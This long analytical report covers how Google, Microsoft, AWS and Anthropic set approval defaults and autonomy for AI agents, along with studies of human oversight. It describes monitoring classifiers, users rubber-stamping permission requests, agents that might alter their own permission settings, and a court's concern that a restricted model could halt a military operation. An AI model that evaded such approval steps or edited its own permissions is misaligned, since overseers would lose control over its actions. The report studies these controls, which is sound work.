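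A version of the reimbursement example in another programming language tells the user that amounts above $1,000 need a manager's approval, but the code checks only whether someone confirmed. If the person asking for the money clicks "Confirm", the tool reports that a manager approved the payment. A company that copied this sample could end up with a record of approvals that no manager gave. To prevent this, it would have to send each request to a manager, for instance by email or chat, and check who replied. ADK also allows a "supervising system" to confirm instead of a person.

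In another example, a manager can approve fewer days of leave than an employee requested, but the code prevents the manager from approving more. The shop could use the same design to let a colleague reduce a refund but not increase it.

Google chose stricter defaults for CodeMender, its own agent for finding and fixing security flaws in software. The preview that Google Cloud released in July 2026 required a person to confirm every file change and command by default. Google added an optional sandbox on 4 August and turned it on by default eight days later. OpenAI is likewise more cautious with ChatGPT Agent than with AgentKit. One reason may be that a company knows what its own agent is for but can't tell whether a customer's tool will look up an order or pay out money.

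### A week of running time

Since April 2026, Google's Agent Runtime, which runs finished agents on Google's servers, has supported operations lasting up to seven days. That maximum alone does little to protect a business using the agent; the programmer would have to set a shorter limit. Foundry cuts off an ordinary MCP call after 100 seconds, but this wouldn't stop an agent from making hundreds of quick calls.

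Since November, Google has also let programmers put ADK agents in a "deferred" queue, which runs them at quieter times and halves the price of the model's work. Refunds would suit this queue, since most customers can wait a few hours for their money. But the agent may then request confirmation when nobody is at work, so the discount gives the shop a small financial reason to remove the confirmation step.

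### What Google's administrators can lock

Google's computer-use tool, which lets an agent operate a browser, has one of the clearest divisions of control over autonomy between programmers and administrators on any of these platforms. It has confirmation policies for actions such as financial transactions and changes to data. Since October, programmers have been able to override individual policies, while administrators can impose rules on the whole organisation. An administrator could therefore require confirmation for an agent that issues refunds by clicking through a payment website. As Google Cloud describes it, the administrator's rule applies to the computer-use tool, so it wouldn't cover an agent that calls a refund function directly.

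For other tools, administrators can set rules at Google's Agent Gateway, which resembles AWS's gateway. A rule can allow or deny a call based on the tool's name or on whether the tool only reads data. A rule denying all tools that change data would stop the refund agent from issuing refunds.

Google also offers a preview of "semantic governance policies", which customers write in plain English. The system checks each proposed tool call against these rules and, by default, against the user's request. A language model appears to do at least some of the checking, because Google reports how much text the system runs through one. The shop could try a rule that permits refunds only when the customer describes damage in transit, which would be hard to express in AWS's Cedar language. But a model can misjudge a complaint, so a numerical limit still belongs in code.

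Administrators of Gemini Enterprise mostly control access. Users of Google Workspace, Google's email and office software, can use Gemini Enterprise agents by default, according to *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents*. An administrator can turn this off and then allow only selected agents. Administrators can also decide, separately for each department, whether the product's Business edition and its agents may use Workspace data to take actions, according to Google's *Turn Gemini Enterprise on or off for users*.

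In May 2026 Google put its security settings for AI and agents in Workspace in one console, according to Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026). The shop could use these controls to keep agents out of its email, but restricting access doesn't make an agent ask a manager before it pays a refund.

### The refund agent on both services

A routine can start a Foundry agent at a set time. Microsoft's *Automate agents with routines (preview)* says routines are unsuitable for important live work while the feature is in preview. To start an agent when a complaint arrives by email, the shop could use Azure Logic Apps, a workflow automation service that Microsoft has connected to Foundry's agents. On Google's platform, the shop's own program can send the email to the agent.

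| Setting | Microsoft Foundry | Google's platform with ADK |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A routine, a Logic Apps workflow or the shop's program | The shop's program |
| Tools | Every tool on a connected MCP server, unless the programmer lists the allowed ones | The tools the programmer adds, subject to any gateway rules |
| Credentials | A shared key, the agent's own identity, the project's identity or the user's | The agent's own identity or the user's |
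| Approval | On by default for MCP tools; the programmer marks other functions | Off until the programmer adds it |
| Running time | 100 seconds for an ordinary MCP call; the programmer has to limit the whole job | Up to seven days, unless the programmer sets less |
| Who can stop it | Anyone with permission to manage the agent | Whoever manages the agent, or an administrator who blocks its tools at the gateway |

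On both services, the programmer chooses the trigger, the credentials and the approval rule, and must add any useful limit on running time. If the programmer keeps Foundry's default for an MCP refund tool, the agent runs at L4 when a person answers the approval requests and at L5 when code answers them. An ADK agent triggered by an email runs at L5 unless the programmer adds a human step.

Microsoft suggests shared keys for simple internal tools and offers the user's own credentials for access to personal data. Neither suits an overnight refund agent well, so the agent's own identity is probably the best choice, as in Copilot Studio.

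### Gemini and Claude on the same platform

Google's platform also sells Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok, Meta's Muse and DeepSeek's models, so Google's role as host can be separated from its role as model developer. If the shop replaced Gemini with Claude in its refund agent, the seven-day maximum would stay the same because Google sets it as the host. The confirmation setting should also stay the same because it is part of the refund tool's code. The main difference would be the model's training, which affects things like how readily the agent stops to ask about an odd complaint.

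On Google's platform, customers who use Gemini generally have at least as many settings for autonomy as those who use Claude, and at times they have had more. Google Cloud launched its semantic policies in June 2026 but didn't extend them to Claude and other companies' models until late October, so Gemini customers had an extra control on their agents in the meantime. Google also lists only its own models for the half-price queue, which gives Gemini customers a cheaper way to run agents unattended.

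Gemini customers have lost some control over the model. Two models Google released in July ignore the customer's value for "temperature", a setting that affects how varied a model's answers are. Google made this change as the models' developer, and it doesn't affect who approves an agent's actions, such as refunds.

Relying on one company for everything carries a less visible risk. A business that uses Gemini, ADK and Agent Runtime depends on Google for the model's caution, the confirmation default and the maximum running time. If Google relaxed all three, the business would have only its own rules to limit its agents. Replacing Gemini with Claude would bring in a second company's judgement about when to ask, but the business would still have to turn on confirmation itself.

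## Claude sold through the clouds: what the developer can still see and forbid

A company that replaces Gemini with Claude on Google's platform also accepts Anthropic's rules for using Claude. The same rules apply to customers who buy Claude through Amazon or Microsoft. How much of this use Anthropic can see depends on the cloud and, since the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, on the model.

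### Where Claude runs and who can read the prompts

On Bedrock, AWS runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer can't enter. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the general rule is that AWS doesn't store customers' prompts or share them with developers, and that software checks for abuse without human access. If the shop's refund agent runs on an older Claude model there, Anthropic can't read the complaints or see the refunds.

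Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models, are exceptions. To use either one, customers must let AWS send their prompts and the model's outputs to Anthropic, which keeps them for 30 days and may have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By contrast, for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only the traffic that software flags, and eligible customers can ask it to store none, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

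Sharing is off on Bedrock until a customer turns it on, but a single developer may be able to do that. Securosis, a security research firm, complains that anyone with the right key can turn on sharing for a whole account with one command, perhaps before the security team knows the feature exists. Google asks for consent once per project, and administrators can limit who may give it.

Google also runs Claude on its own servers and monitors its use, according to Google Cloud. If its software detects something suspicious, Google may store the prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Customers with a master agreement, which is separate from Google's standard terms, are exempt from this storage by default, and others can apply for an exemption. For Fable and Mythos, Google logs every prompt and response and keeps them for up to 30 days. Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos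 5 must also let Google share that data with Anthropic.

Microsoft leaves more of the work to Anthropic. In April 2026, Foundry still sent Claude requests to Anthropic's servers (Sondre, 2026, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*). Customers can now choose between Azure's servers and Anthropic's, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). But according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, even on Azure, Anthropic operates the model and is the data processor, meaning it handles the data on the customer's behalf. Microsoft is the data processor for other companies' models that it hosts as a ready-made service in Foundry.

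InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can send flagged content from Azure to Anthropic's staff for review. It also quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry because of how the service handles data.

Microsoft offers an option that stops Anthropic from keeping prompts after answering them. The option presumably excludes Fable 5, because Anthropic keeps prompts sent to that model for 30 days on every platform, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. In June Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the 30-day requirement.

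| | Amazon Bedrock | Google's platform | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Claude runs | AWS's servers | Google's servers | Azure's or Anthropic's servers |
| Who may read prompts | Normally nobody; Anthropic for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Google, if software flags them; also Anthropic for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, if software flags them |
| Who watches for misuse | AWS; also Anthropic for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Google; also Anthropic for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
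| Who can cut a customer off | Anthropic, probably through AWS | Google; Anthropic, probably through Google | Anthropic, and probably Microsoft |

Anthropic reserves the right to limit, suspend or end the access of anyone who breaks its usage policy, including cloud customers. On Bedrock it can't enter the accounts that run the model, so it would presumably have to ask AWS to act. Google uses its own monitoring to enforce Anthropic's terms and can suspend a customer from its agent platform or from all of Google Cloud, which would also cut the customer off from any website or records it keeps there.

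### What prompts reveal about approval

Even a developer that receives every prompt may be unable to tell whether a person approved an agent's actions. Suppose the shop's agent runs on Fable 5, and the model requests a $120 refund. The shop's software might show the request to a manager, pay once the manager approves, and then send the model a message that the refund went through. Without an approval step, the software would pay at once and could send the same message. Anthropic also can't link a business's separate requests into one session, so it would struggle to work out how long the agent had been running alone.

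A forbidden use is often easier to detect than a skipped human review. If someone asks Claude to write ransomware, the request itself is evidence. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That figure covers breaches of several sets of terms, including the rules on which countries may use Claude, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic catches businesses that skip required reviews.

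### When Anthropic requires a person

Anthropic's usage policy requires human review in some cases, and the requirement recently became broader. In 2025, the rules for high-risk uses, such as legal and financial advice, applied only when consumers would see the model's output, and they expressly excluded dealings between businesses. A new version, announced in the *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), took effect on 12 November. The *Usage Policy* now applies the requirements to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, whether or not a consumer sees it.

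The policy lists 11 high-risk areas, including medicine, credit, insurance, housing and employment. Before a company acts on a recommendation in one of these areas or passes it on as advice, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The company must also tell the individual concerned that it used AI.

Suppose a company uses Claude in Copilot Studio to build an agent that ranks job applicants overnight. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the company could have argued that the ranking didn't need human review because it was internal and no consumer saw it. Now a qualified person has to review the ranking before the company rejects anyone. The policy also binds people who use products built on Claude, so it applies to the person who built the agent, who may never have read it.

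Much business use remains exempt from human review because it doesn't involve advice or a decision about a particular individual. An agent that compares suppliers' prices needs no reviewer. An agent that applies a fixed rule without using the model's judgement about the individual doesn't need one either. If a bank moved a lending rule out of its prompt and into an Agentforce script, it might therefore no longer need a reviewer under Anthropic's policy.

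Refunds for broken kettles aren't on the list either. If the shop used Claude to talk to customers, it would have to tell them they were dealing with AI, but the agent could pay every refund without approval. Where the law permits, an insurer's agent can pay a claim in full without review, but a qualified person must review a refusal or a reduced payment, because Anthropic wrote the rule to protect the person making the claim. A company worried about overpayment has to add its own approval step.

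For machines that could injure someone, Anthropic requires that a qualified person be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, but it doesn't require approval before each action. Limits on things like speed or force must work independently of the model, as a cap in the shop's refund tool would. These conditions allow something close to L5.

A separate clause makes whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for keeping its actions within the policy, including actions it takes through tools. The policy sets no general rules for what may trigger an agent, whose credentials it may use or how long it may run.

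### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic's policy also prohibits ordinary customers from using Claude to develop or operate weapons, but the company can negotiate different terms with governments. Its dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether Anthropic could keep such terms in place when a powerful customer objected.

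US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for defence work were looser than the commercial ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

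In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all of its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, and that existing law did not address the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 and gave them three days to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies if they refused. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

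The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

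Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept selling Claude to other customers during the dispute. Microsoft made Claude generally available in Foundry, and Amazon and Google added Fable 5. Part of the industry's support for Anthropic in court was a brief from Industry Trade Associations (2026), a group that included TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council. Some employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. These briefs are weaker evidence of the cloud companies' views than their continued sales of Claude.

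### Two courts on what Anthropic controls

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, and both courts had to consider how much control a developer keeps over a model after delivering it. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found in August that Anthropic had no backdoor into the department's copy of Claude. The usage limits were "purely contractual", and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. The government's version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

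Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions indefinitely. The judges also took seriously the possibility that an overly restricted model would shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had enforced its restrictions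 openly.

The courts applied different laws, but their accounts of Anthropic's technical control are compatible. Anthropic couldn't change the model the department was already using, but it could change how the next one behaved. A commercial customer on Bedrock is in a similar position. Anthropic can't switch on an approval step in the shop's refund agent, but the next version of Claude may question odd refunds more often or less often.

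A model's safeguards can affect a customer directly, without anyone at Anthropic having to discover a breach of contract. Earlier, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to resolve the problem.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The surviving designation remains in force in the meantime.

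### Forbidding a use and choosing its approval steps

Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in the appeals court, argues that a supplier embedded in military systems shouldn't keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The objection has some force, because a customer that has built its work around a model can't replace it quickly. But a contractual limit is a weak veto when the developer can neither see a breach nor stop it. The department was also free to buy from someone else, as Lin noted, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

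Anthropic could refuse to approve two uses of its model, but it could not make the Defense Department accept its terms, and by its own account the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. An ordinary business has less power to negotiate than the department, but it too can usually switch developers.

The restriction on lethal autonomous warfare is close to an autonomy setting, because it appears to depend on whether a person takes part in the decision to use force. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, so it wasn't objecting to military work in general. Even if a contract requires a person to take part, the customer still decides who that person is, what they see and how long they have to answer. Anthropic's review rule for hiring leaves employers similar choices. It requires a qualified reviewer with real authority, but an employer could still give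 that reviewer a thousand applications a day.

The customer has even more freedom in uses that Anthropic permits without human review. The shop's agent could refund the wrong customers every night without breaking Anthropic's rules on human review. Anthropic could still withdraw access if the shop used Claude for fraud, but that power does little to correct a badly chosen refund limit.

Anthropic describes a similar division in *Trustworthy agents in practice*. In its own apps, it lets users choose whether to always allow, require approval for, or block each action. When other companies build agents, Anthropic can only encourage them to think carefully about the tools and permissions they grant. Anthropic also trains Claude to pause when a task is ambiguous instead of guessing, and that training carries over to every cloud.

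## How much autonomy companies grant: a practitioner survey and a million tool calls

Product documents and usage policies show what a company may let an agent do, but not what companies actually allow. The best evidence of that comes from a survey of people who build agents and from Anthropic's records of how customers use Claude. Both suggest that people still take part in most agents' work, though neither counts the agents that start on their own and act without approval.

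### What builders say about their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams whose agents had real users and on 306 survey replies, all collected between April and November 2025. Its main survey results come from the 86 replies about systems in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so many results rest on far fewer answers.

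| Finding | Result | Answers behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most 10 steps before it needs its user | 68% | 60 survey replies |
| The agent runs at most 4 steps before it needs its user | 47% | 60 survey replies |
| The agent mainly serves people, not other software | 92.5% | 67 survey replies |
| People check the quality of its output | 74% | 31 survey replies |
| The team uses a closed model, such as Claude or GPT | 17 of 20 | Interviews |
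| The agent follows a workflow that the team laid out in advance | 16 of 20 | Interviews |
| The team wrote its own agent software | 17 of 20 | Interviews |

The 68% represents about 41 systems. The 60 answers didn't come from a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would only place the true figure between about 56% and 80%. The remaining third could run for dozens of steps or more, and a few had no limit, according to The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight*.

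A low number of steps doesn't necessarily mean that an employee approves anything. The survey asked how many steps could run before the system required input from its user, and the user could be a customer or another program. The shop's refund agent might look up the order, pay the refund, write to the customer and then wait for a reply. Its builder could truthfully answer "four or fewer", even though nobody at the shop had seen the payment.

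The interviews give better evidence that teams restrict their agents on purpose. For example, one AI agent in insurance always checks a patient's coverage, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, then the risks. The model works freely within each step but can't change the order. Six teams only let their agents read information. One of these agents investigates faults in a company's online services and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out themselves. Only one team lets an agent explore without a set workflow. That agent works in a sandbox, and automatic tests check its changes before they take effect. Salesforce's move to fixed steps in Agentforce fits the same pattern.

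Pan and colleagues found that teams limit agents' steps because problems are complex, the model's planning is unpredictable and long runs are slow. Of the 29 or so respondents who ranked their challenges, 38% put technical performance first, while only 3% chose transparency and governance. Most of these limits therefore seem intended to make the agent work, and teams might relax them as models become more reliable. Pan and colleagues think teams could deliberately keep humans involved, because many of these jobs need expert judgement that automatic checks can't supply.

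### Teams that bypassed the agent builders

Of the 20 teams, 17 wrote their own agent software and called the model directly. The other three used programming toolkits such as LangChain, so apparently no team built its agent in a product like Copilot Studio or Agentforce. The reasons for writing their own software included the need to connect with the company's own systems, the simplicity of the basic agent loop, and security rules that prohibited some outside software. Two teams had started with a toolkit but abandoned it before putting the agent into production.

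Toolkits were more common in the survey, where about 61% of the respondents, who numbered fewer than 30, used one. But a toolkit is code for programmers to build on, and the survey didn't cover products that let an office worker assemble an agent from menus. The study therefore can't show whether an agent builder's defaults affect its customers.

It does show that engineers who write their own software often choose tight limits even when no platform sets them by default. Some of these teams may still have used a model supplied by a cloud host, since a direct call can go to Bedrock or to Anthropic.

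In 15 of the 20 cases, the agent's users worked at different businesses from the engineers. Many of these engineering teams were probably suppliers, like smaller versions of Salesforce or HubSpot, and their customers received an agent whose limits someone else had largely set. One team adjusted its agent by hand for each client, so customers could presumably influence some settings.

Model developers affected these agents mainly by releasing new versions of their models. A team tunes its instructions and tests to one model's behavior, so a newer model can break the agent even if it is more capable. Pan and colleagues report that some teams kept old models running beside new ones for this reason. These teams could decide when to switch but had no control over how the next model would behave.

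The sample favours skilled and successful teams. The researchers found their first interviewees through their own professional contacts, and most of the teams were in the Americas. They advertised the survey at a Berkeley conference on agents, through an online course, at a meetup and on social media. Most respondents who gave a role were technical staff, and anyone who worked on several agents could describe the most developed one. Someone who builds an agent without telling the security team, like the maker in Microsoft's help-desk example, would probably not have seen the survey.

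Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how practitioners work and warn against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study best supports the conclusion that experienced teams limit autonomy deliberately, but it does not establish that two-thirds of all business agents stop within 10 steps.

### A million actions, one at a time

Anthropic could study agents without relying on their builders' descriptions. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. The calls came from the company's public interface, through which customers' software uses Claude. Claude read each call, along with the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, and judged how the agent was working.

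A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. In 80%, the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. When its researchers checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For instance, it might mistake a customer's message that the agent was sorting for an instruction from someone supervising the agent. The estimates could also miss human involvement, because a company may review an action in its own software after Claude has requested it. The 73% is therefore an upper bound only on the involvement visible in the text Claude processes, and total involvement could be higher.

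The share of tool calls that involve a person can also differ greatly from the share of agents that do. Suppose a programmer supervises one coding agent that makes 900 calls, while 25 shops run unattended refund agents that make four calls each. A person is involved in 90% of the calls, but 25 of the 26 agents run alone. The real sample also leans towards coding, with software engineering making up nearly half of the calls and no other field, including customer service and finance, more than a few percent.

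The figure for irreversible actions needs the same caution. It represents about 8,000 calls, and many of the remaining calls were presumably steps such as reading a file or looking up a record. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so the refund agent does something irreversible every time it answers a complaint, even if most of its calls are harmless lookups.

People also appeared to take part less often in harder work, in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, compared with 87% on the simplest, such as editing a line of code. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Some of the most independent agents did routine office work, such as sending meeting reminders or watching an inbox for urgent messages, which Claude rated as low risk. Agents that sorted customer service requests also scored high for autonomy.

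### What a developer can't see

The study describes its data only as traffic from the public interface and from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It doesn't mention Amazon Bedrock, Google's platform or Microsoft Foundry. Bedrock's traffic was almost certainly missing, because AWS didn't share customers' prompts with model developers at the time. The results may therefore leave out many of the businesses that buy Claude through a cloud host, which could give their agents more or less autonomy than Anthropic's direct customers do.

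Even for direct customers, Anthropic couldn't link separate requests into sessions, so the researchers had to judge each call without knowing what the agent did next. They found agents trading cryptocurrency on their own but couldn't tell whether the trades went through. They suspected that many of the most dangerous-looking calls, including apparent thefts of data, came from security tests.

A company that runs an agent builder could answer some of these questions more easily. HubSpot, for example, could look at its customers' review settings. The developer's one advantage is that it can compare agents built with many different products.

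### Claude Code and its old default

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it makes both the product and the model. During the study, Claude Code required approval by default before it changed a file or ran a command. Users could turn this off, so Staufer and colleagues rated it from L1 to L4, depending on its mode.

People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

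The figures show that many people abandon a default that keeps interrupting them. Most Microsoft customers who received multifactor authentication by default kept it, but it adds a step at sign-in, while a coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. Still, experienced users kept at least some manual approval in more than half of their sessions, which is consistent with the default having a lasting effect on some people.

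These data can't show how large that effect was, because no comparable group began with automatic approval. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. They may have wanted more autonomy from the beginning or moved on to projects where constant approval was impractical. Experienced users may also interrupt more often simply because they give Claude harder work that needs more correction. A proper test would randomly assign new users one default or the other and compare their settings months later.

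Programmers' behaviour is also a poor guide to how administrators behave. A programmer who turns off approval saves their own time, can watch the agent work, and can usually test or undo what it did. An administrator is responsible for agents that other people use and never sees most of the requests. That may make administrators slower to remove an approval step, or less likely to consider removing it.

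Interruption also can't replace approval when an agent works overnight. If the shop stops requiring approval for refunds that start at two in the morning, no one will be watching to step in.

### A new default in August 2026

Anthropic has since changed the default. In March 2026, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission requests and that many eventually stopped paying close attention. Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier checks each tool call in place of the user, sorting actions into safe and unsafe. At first, users had to turn auto mode on, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

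Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August that auto mode had become the default that day for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The classifier tries to block actions that are destructive or irreversible, or that affect something outside the user's systems. When it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

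More recently, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users were approving 97% of requests under the old default. As of June, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the checks altogether.

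These numbers are strong evidence that a cautious preset can become much less effective when it gets in the way of work. They also help explain why the change of default may have mattered less to some users than it appears to. Switching to auto mode added a classifier for users who had already turned off every check, but it took away an effective review from those who had read each request carefully.

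The careful group may have been small. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' attention also faded, as they refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

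The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and they faced no consequences for what they approved. An engineer working on a live payment system would probably do better. Anthropic also designed the study and benefits from the result, since Claude is more useful when it can work for hours without stopping. But the gap is so large that even a much more attentive group would have done worse than the classifier.

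Another comparison uses real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work.

The experiment also affects how to read the million tool calls. If a person was involved in 73% of them but usually approved requests without reading them, much of that involvement gave little protection. People were more critical of larger decisions. According to Anthropic, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than safety, but the difference still supports asking a manager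 to review only the few unusual refunds.

### Who could change the setting

Anthropic initially left auto mode off by default for its Enterprise plan and for Claude Code customers on Bedrock, Google's platform and Foundry, to give administrators time to review the change. The mode had become available on the three clouds in June, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026). Anthropic planned to work with the cloud companies to make it the default there within about a month. In an update of 22 October, it still promised to email Enterprise administrators before the default changed for their organisations.

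A company's administrators can choose the starting mode for everyone or turn auto mode off. Their rules override those that individual programmers add, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code for Enterprise*. Garner Health, a health technology company, used these controls to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto, which sells payroll software, adopted auto mode because repeated permission requests were leading its engineers to skip permission checks entirely. Both companies decided how much autonomy their staff's agents would have by adopting a mode that Anthropic had built.

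Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that the company can temporarily turn off Claude Code's auto mode from its servers, and new sessions then start with manual approval. It has no such switch for an agent that a shop builds in Agentforce. Anthropic has this control because it makes Claude Code, and a developer that sold only the model wouldn't have it.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a more cautious approach to the same kind of agent, on a platform where scientists use coding agents to prepare and run large computing jobs. The platform's operators preset an approval policy for every agent. An agent may edit files in the user's project without asking, but it needs permission to write elsewhere in the user's files or to submit a job. One reason for these limits is that an agent with wider access could change its own permission settings. So far, the operators have not moved any type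 of action to their fully automatic level.

The change to Claude Code also offers a better way to measure how much defaults affect what users do. Anthropic could compare people who signed up shortly before 14 August with those who signed up shortly after. If most people in both groups kept the mode they started with, that would show the default clearly matters. If the earlier group soon turned off manual approval, users' own preferences would explain more of their behaviour.

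### When the model stops to ask

A developer can also affect autonomy by training a model to ask questions. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a reposted summary of the findings.

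Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of these stops. Another 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation, so most stops had little to do with permission. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%).

This is good evidence that a model's behaviour can lower an agent's autonomy without a change in its settings. It doesn't show how much of the behaviour comes from training, because Anthropic also wrote the software around the model, including a planning mode that encourages Claude to consult the user. Running Claude and another developer's model in identical software would better separate the effects of training and software. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

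The effect may also be much weaker in a business agent. A programmer using Claude Code is usually there to answer its questions, but an agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask.

Anthropic argues that a model's abilities alone don't determine how long people let it work. The typical turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, whereas new models might have caused jumps if capability were the only factor. Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The steady rise is suggestive, but jumps could be hard to see because Anthropic averaged the figures over seven days and users may adopt new models gradually.

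### Three influences, but more than three parties

Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy agents have in practice. The Claude Code data support this. The model asks questions, users change their approval settings as they gain experience, and the product determines which settings they start with.

The conclusion seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a deliberate decision by the agent's developer. This is mostly a difference in definition, since their levels describe an agent's design, while Anthropic measures what happens once people use it.

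Anthropic has an interest in shared responsibility, because a developer that is only one of three influences is easier to excuse when a customer's agent causes harm. The same study advises policymakers against requiring people to approve every action. Such a requirement would make Anthropic's own agents slower and less attractive. The company's later experiment supports the view that constant approval protects people poorly, but it tested coding tools. A rule for payments or medical decisions could require far fewer and more meaningful approvals.

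Claude Code is also an unusual case to generalise from, because Anthropic makes both the model and the product, and so controls two of the three influences on the agent's autonomy. When the shop builds its refund agent in Agentforce, Salesforce makes the product, and "the user" could mean the customer, the maker or an administrator. Counting three influences leaves out how power is divided within the deploying company, where much of the decision about a business agent is made.

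### Where the evidence agrees

Pan and colleagues used very different methods from Anthropic, but both found extensive human involvement and agents that do less on their own than they could. Each study also partly fills a gap in the other. The builders Pan and colleagues surveyed can describe reviews after the model's last call, which Anthropic can't see. Anthropic's sample includes thousands of customers who never attended a conference on agents.

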